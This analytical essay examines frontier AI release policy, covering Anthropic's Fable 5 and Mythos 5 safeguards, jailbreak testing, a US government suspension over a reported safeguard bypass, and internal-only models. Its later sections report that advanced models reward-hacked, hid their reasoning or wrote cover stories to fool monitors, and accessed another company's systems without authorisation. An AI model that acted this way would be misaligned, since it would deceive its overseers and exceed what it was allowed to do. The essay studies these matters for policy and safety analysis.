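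A defender of Glasswing can reply that organisations can be protected without having access themselves. When Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who uses Windows benefits, so it makes sense to start with the companies whose software runs on the most machines. For most of the 150 or so organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it leaves out a water company or hospital that runs old software of its own, which no launch partner will inspect. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had access then, at most one in a thousand of those Anthropic expected to need it.

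Even if Anthropic chose sensibly, it was a private company making the choice, and a vendor it turned down could not appeal to any official. Anthropic seems to have recognized this problem, since it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

### One week in June

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a public release would need very robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop". It added that, as far as it knew, no other developer had developed them either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

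The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic can hardly have built the safeguards in a week. It says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch and spent weeks testing them with outsiders. Presumably the safeguards existed on 2 June, and the company had either not finished evaluating them or not updated its text.

The standard also seems to have changed. In its launch announcement, Anthropic recalled its April promise to wait for safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse", but also wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible". (A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, while an ordinary one may unlock only a single kind.) Its goal was now to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

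### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing organisations. It also planned a broader system of trusted access, in which it would vet users and then give them a version with fewer restrictions.

Classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable 5. When they detect a request in one of three areas, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user sees a notice.

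| Area | What the classifiers look for | Anthropic's reason | Legitimate users likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing exploits, and other steps in an attack such as scouting a network | The model makes attacks easier and cheaper | Security testers, and programmers whose work resembles theirs |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on these subjects | A narrow block on bioweapons questions might no longer be enough | Biologists, chemists and drug companies |
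| Distillation | Large-scale attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers | The rival could release a similar model without safeguards | People who collect answers in bulk for another purpose |

This design combines staged release with hosted access. In 2019 OpenAI gave everyone a weaker GPT-2 for every purpose, whereas Anthropic gives everyone the strong model for most purposes and uses a weaker one only for risky questions, so ordinary uses such as writing a novel are unaffected. The design works only as long as the weaker model is safe enough to answer those questions. Axios reports that Opus 4.8, the weaker model, cannot complete the high-risk tasks, but the weaker model also gets stronger with each new generation.

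Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that might be, and many that are almost certainly innocent. It compares the extra blocking to a safety margin, since a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only innocent material. In early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including that of business customers, because some attacks can be recognised only by reading many requests together. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that safety monitoring and possible government access had become related issues.

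### What 1,000 hours of failed attacks show

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that was allowed 400 turns and could start again whenever a classifier blocked it. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the public system on realistic tasks.

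These are good results, but a thousand hours of testing can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three successes per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 attackers of similar skill, each working an hour a day, would still find about three universal jailbreaks a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty could not show that.

The UK AI Security Institute's result is more informative. In a brief first period with the model, its testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak but did not complete one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this in its own launch announcement. But attackers have no time limit, and the result suggests that a skilled team with a few more weeks might have succeeded.

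### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government directive based on export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off access to both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

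An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and also sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

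Anthropic made three objections. It argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. It also argued that no developer can rule out jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Finally, it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a fair and open procedure.

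The first objection is the argument from marginal risk, and it is strong on the facts that Anthropic reports. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a way around a model's safeguards can matter even if its first use yields nothing dangerous. Neither Anthropic nor an official reading the report on 12 June could have known that day how much further the method would go. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

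The second objection is right about the technology. Anthropic had written on 9 June that jailbreaks would remain possible, so finding one three days later does little to show that the launch was a mistake. But nobody outside the government knows whether officials were demanding perfection or just wanted time to read the report.

The choice of export controls is hard to defend. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a Canadian nurse who uses Fable 5 to plan her shifts is not a threat. The order dealt with the reported danger only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones and so shut everyone out. The order was also much less clear than Italy's order against ChatGPT. Within two weeks of the Italian order, OpenAI had a public list of requirements and deadlines, while Anthropic had to negotiate with the government to find out what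 would satisfy it.

### The return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

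Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Its benefit is doubtful, because the system passes the requests it catches to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. If the bypass was harmless, as Anthropic claimed, programmers were being interrupted more often mainly to reassure the government. The classifier was worthwhile if the bypass was the start of something worse, but in that case the government's concern was reasonable.

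Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The finding is awkward for the department, which had ordered the suspension while the old safeguards were in place.

To avoid a repetition, Anthropic started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Its draft asks four questions:

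- How much can the attacker now do that he could not do with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does the jailbreak allow?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain the technique?

On this scale, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison is correct. A shared scale would have given both sides a better basis for argument in June than the word "jailbreak". One weakness is that the first question relies on a shifting baseline, as the marginal-risk test does. Another is that the answer to the fourth can change overnight, since a technique that only one expert knows becomes available to everyone once he posts it online.

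Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers, but for the time being the company and the government had settled the matter between themselves.

### "Slow and costly" as a standard

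Critics of release have often assumed that a developer must be able to prevent misuse. Anthropic's standard requires only that misuse be slow and costly. A simple model shows what that can achieve. Suppose that finding a jailbreak costs an attacker C, that each use of it earns him G, and that he can use it n times before Anthropic notices and blocks it. Then

profit = n × G − C

With invented figures of $100,000 for C and $20,000 for G, the attacker breaks even after five uses. If Anthropic stops him after three, he loses $40,000, and if it stops him after 20, he makes $300,000. The classifiers raise C, and the monitoring lowers n. A jailbreak can therefore exist without being worth finding. Banks think about safes the same way, since any safe can be opened, but a good one takes longer to open than a burglar has before the guard comes round.

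The comparison also shows where the standard is too weak. Some attackers are not after money, and an intelligence service may spend millions on one break-in. Others need only one success. If Anthropic closes an attacker's account after an hour, he can keep using any exploit he has already obtained until somebody fixes the flaw. The model also has each attacker paying C himself, but criminals share and sell techniques, and the second one to use a technique may pay almost nothing.

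For these reasons the standard works better for crimes that need many attempts, such as routine extortion, than for a single catastrophe. It works worst for biological weapons, because closing an account does nothing about a virus that someone has already made. Anthropic's safeguards partly reflect this, since the company blocked most biology and chemistry outright, which considerably hindered scientists.

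The alternative standard, that a developer may release only a model that nobody can misuse, is clear, but no language model meets it. It would have ruled out Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and every other chatbot since ChatGPT. Some critics would welcome that, but those who object to Fable 5 in particular need a standard that it fails and weaker models pass. The obvious candidate is marginal risk, which requires a stronger model to be harder to misuse in proportion to the extra damage it could do.

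By that measure Anthropic's reasoning in June was sound, since it claimed to have brought Fable 5's risks down to about those of models already on sale. The trouble is that "slow and costly" has no numbers attached. One would want to know how many hours of expert work a universal jailbreak takes and how many hours pass before Anthropic notices it. The bounty gives a rough lower limit for the first. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave no figure for the second. The Amazon episode is not encouraging on this point, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its own monitoring had caught the technique before the government wrote. (The researchers may have asked for too little to attract attention.)

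### What legitimate users paid

The share of sessions affected, fewer than 5% on average, varied widely between users. Someone who writes marketing copy may never trigger a classifier, while a molecular biologist who bought Fable 5 for her research got Opus 4.8 for most of it. If she paid by use and Anthropic billed her at Fable's rate, she paid twice Opus's price for that work.

Long tasks are also more likely to trigger a classifier. If a typical session has 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering one, a 5% rate per session means about 0.26% per request. At that rate, an automated programming job with 400 requests would have about a 64% chance of triggering a classifier at least once. Real requests are not independent, and a job that has nothing to do with security may never trigger one. But Anthropic advertised Fable 5 mainly for long and complex tasks, where its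 lead over other models was largest.

Almost everyone the classifiers stop is innocent. Suppose that 40,000 of a million sessions trigger a classifier, and 100 of those belong to criminals. The users in the other 39,900 get a weaker answer. If each loses a dollar's worth of time, the total loss is $39,900, or about $400 for each criminal hindered. That loss is well worth accepting if the criminal would otherwise have shut down a hospital, but not if he would have got the same help from another chatbot.

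During the 19-day suspension, every customer had to use Opus 4.8 or some other model. At a rate of 5% of sessions, the fallback to Opus under Anthropic's deliberately strict safeguards would take 380 days to affect as many sessions (19 ÷ 0.05). So if use was steady, the government's order reduced quality for users about as much as a full year of those safeguards. This comparison leaves out the defenders who lost Mythos 5. They were hit hardest because they had no equivalent to switch to, unless they still had Mythos Preview.

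*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, says that Fable 5 also gives deliberately worse answers about how to build cutting-edge AI. Anthropic did not list this among the safeguards in its launch announcement. If the article is right, users may believe these poor answers, whereas users who know that a weaker model has answered can look elsewhere.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

After July Anthropic widened access by blocking fewer public requests and admitting more people to Mythos. It revised the biology safeguards, which substantially reduced false alarms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). This still restricts use of the model, since customers get its findings but can't ask it for anything else. By September Anthropic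 was also inviting selected American organisations to use Mythos for life sciences, according to R&D World.

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, each for a different kind of security work, and members of Glasswing moved to the one called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's support page, independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the level called Defense Access. This partly answers the complaint about kingmakers, because people can now apply without an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

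Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. They again share one set of weights, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and they cost a fifth less than the June models. They are the strongest models Anthropic offers to customers, though the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55).

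Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks hindered users without protecting anyone, because its classifiers were imprecise. That is plausible, because Anthropic had admitted from the start that it was blocking too much in order to release sooner. But a company can also reduce blocks by accepting more risk. To tell which happened, outsiders would have to attack both versions with the same effort, because the number of blocks falls in either case.

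The gap between Mythos and other models seems to be narrowing. On a test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. A security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tried. This implies that each of the rest had been found by at least one of those models. Anthropic has responded by putting strict cyber safeguards on its ordinary public models too, so a programmer can no longer avoid them by choosing Opus 5.5.

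Trusted access becomes harder to police as it grows. If each organisation with access had a one in 1,000 chance each year of having its login stolen or sold by an employee, the chance of at least one case a year would be about 18% with 200 organisations. With 100,000, Anthropic would expect about 100 cases a year. British officials have already found attackers using illicitly resold access to AI models. Unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic can close a stolen account, but it has to notice the theft first. Until then, the thief can use Mythos without classifiers on the tasks for which Anthropic lifted them.

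## Models kept inside the companies

Anthropic spent a day checking Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models that only insiders could use, and some of those insiders doubted that anyone could release them safely.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the newest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

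Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded when it passes a test. More capable models are also better at getting the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning that models write out before acting. According to the sources, the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning, and some hide it or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors.

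Some sources think researchers can solve the problem. Others are not convinced and want the companies to stop training new models. People have also debated a middle course, in which the companies would keep training but reserve future models for their own use. Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that its staff were worried.

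### What unnamed sources can establish

The argument is very probably taking place, since two dozen people describe it, but their accounts cannot show how many of their colleagues agree with them. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them (an invented figure), two dozen would be about a quarter of one per cent, and a reporter could find that many whether 1% or 60% of the staff were alarmed. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to reporters, and some of the sources work outside both companies. The article's headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than the sources who think the problem can be fixed.

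Unnamed sources are even weaker evidence of what the models did. The article names no test and doesn't say how often the models reportedly hid their reasoning. A model that writes less may be concealing something or may just need fewer steps, and telling which requires an experiment.

Some employees have said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another researcher, Marks, said that concern rises with seniority and that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour (Fortune (2026)). These statements suggest that the fear is not limited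 to a few junior staff, but they do not show that it is justified.

Outside testers have supplied some firmer evidence. METR is a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result, according to METR. A weakness in a monitor does not prove that any model has exploited it, but it undermines a company's claim that it would have noticed if one had.

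### Why an unreleased model can do harm

A model can still harm people outside the company when nobody outside can use it, although until recently both sides mostly assumed otherwise. That assumption was the best defence of keeping Gopher private, and it was close to true in 2021, because Gopher produced text and a person had to act on it. The strongest models now run programs and use networks themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access by its own models at about the same time, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring (Fortune, 2026).

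Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber testing, most of them by Mythos 5. One source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had changed how the labs thought about building larger models safely.

Internal use also matters because companies build their next models with their current ones. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. If later models learn from that data, a fault in one generation could pass to the next. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raises a more deliberate version of this danger in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026): a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ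 from its developer's, might try to corrupt its successor or set itself running inside the company without permission. (An unreleased model is not always a dangerous one. Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell.)

A model kept inside a company first exposes that company's staff and computers to harm. Outsiders send far more requests to a public model than employees send to an internal one, but an internal agent may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the model's weights. In an example with invented figures, a public service gives a billion answers a day, and one in ten million does $100 of damage, for an expected loss of $10,000 a day. Internal agents perform a million actions a day and fail at the same rate, but their greater access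 means each failure does $1 million of damage. Their expected loss is $100,000 a day, from a thousandth of the use. Other figures would reverse the result. Keeping a model inside reduces the number of actions, but whether that limits the damage enough depends on what the company lets the model access.

Outsiders can't check any of this. The public found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within days, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI withdrew it, but nobody outside the company could notice a similar fault in an internal model. Apollo Research points out that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do when one raises an alarm. Testers who receive the finished model shortly before release learn little about these procedures, and Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the July incident,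 which arose much earlier in development.

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that would come from its release. If training and internal use can also cause harm, a critic who finds that remaining harm intolerable has to ask for training to stop. Some of the staff who spoke to Axios had reached that position. The 2023 pause letter had also called for a pause in training, before any model was known to have broken out of a test.

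### The case for internal use

The public can benefit from a model it cannot use. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since the nineteenth century. Hundreds of other problems now have proofs that OpenAI produced with the help of a model it has not released. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, because anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that found it, and few proofs would help a criminal. If a model instead produces a list of unrepaired security flaws, the company has to decide whom to tell.

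The other main reasons for keeping a strong model inside the company are to repair software with it before attackers have anything similar, as Anthropic tried to do with Glasswing, and to gain time to build safeguards. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says OpenAI was also rewriting that framework. On 1 September the company announced that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly soon, but to give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

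A company could go further and sell products built on an internal model for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers general access to the model. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes this as an extension of how the two companies first deployed their most capable models. This approach would limit misuse by customers but do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

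Waiting also has a drawback, according to OpenAI's own argument for gradual change. If the internal models improve for two years while the public versions stay the same, the eventual release will be a larger change than any one of a series of earlier releases would have been.

### Ability in a few hands

The stronger objection to internal use is that it concentrates ability in the firms that own the models. Hosted access let OpenAI decide what its customers could build with GPT-3, but customers could still use the model. When a model is purely internal, the company chooses the research questions, decides which answers to keep and competes against firms that have nothing comparable.

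The advantage may grow by itself if the model speeds up AI research. On 5 November AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If two companies start level and one works twice as fast because of a model it keeps to itself, its lead, measured at the slower company's pace, will be 12 months after one year and 24 months after two. The finding makes this concern more than theoretical, but it does not show that this is happening, because it compares Anthropic with its own past and rivals also use AI in their research.

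Publishing the weights would spread the danger along with the ability. Anyone who opposes both publication and sole company control needs a third party with a say over internal models. The companies began to admit some such parties in the autumn of 2026.

### The embedded assessors

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

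Four companies had already let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though each company approved what confidential information METR could disclose. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

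OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

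| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
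| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks, unpaid; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Under the condition listed in the table, Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model but tell the public nothing about it. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing, but these are the models outsiders wanted to know about. Transluce can say publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will often know that something is missing but not what it is.

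METR published its first results from Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and it resembles OpenAI's worry about the GPT-3 paper. But it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers cannot tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

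In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is some comfort to anyone alarmed by the Axios story, though it covers models from four months before the article.

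Critics think OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

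Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole idea. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. The complaint about ties is valid but hard to remedy quickly, because few people can recognise a model that is faking good behaviour and most of them know one another. The complaint about authority is more serious, since a bank, by comparison, cannot dismiss its supervisor.

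Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. An auditor can verify that a company followed its plan, but if nobody knows whether the plan works, the evidence has to be public so that other researchers can argue about it, and redacted reports are least useful for that.

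### Law before release

Some laws cover models that the public cannot use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the act does not require developers to get permission before training or using a model. The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company places a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then.

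California's act also protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they warn the authorities or their own managers of a catastrophic danger. Gebru had asked for such protection after she left Google. The act does not protect employees who talk to reporters, so the people who spoke to Axios had good reason to withhold their names.
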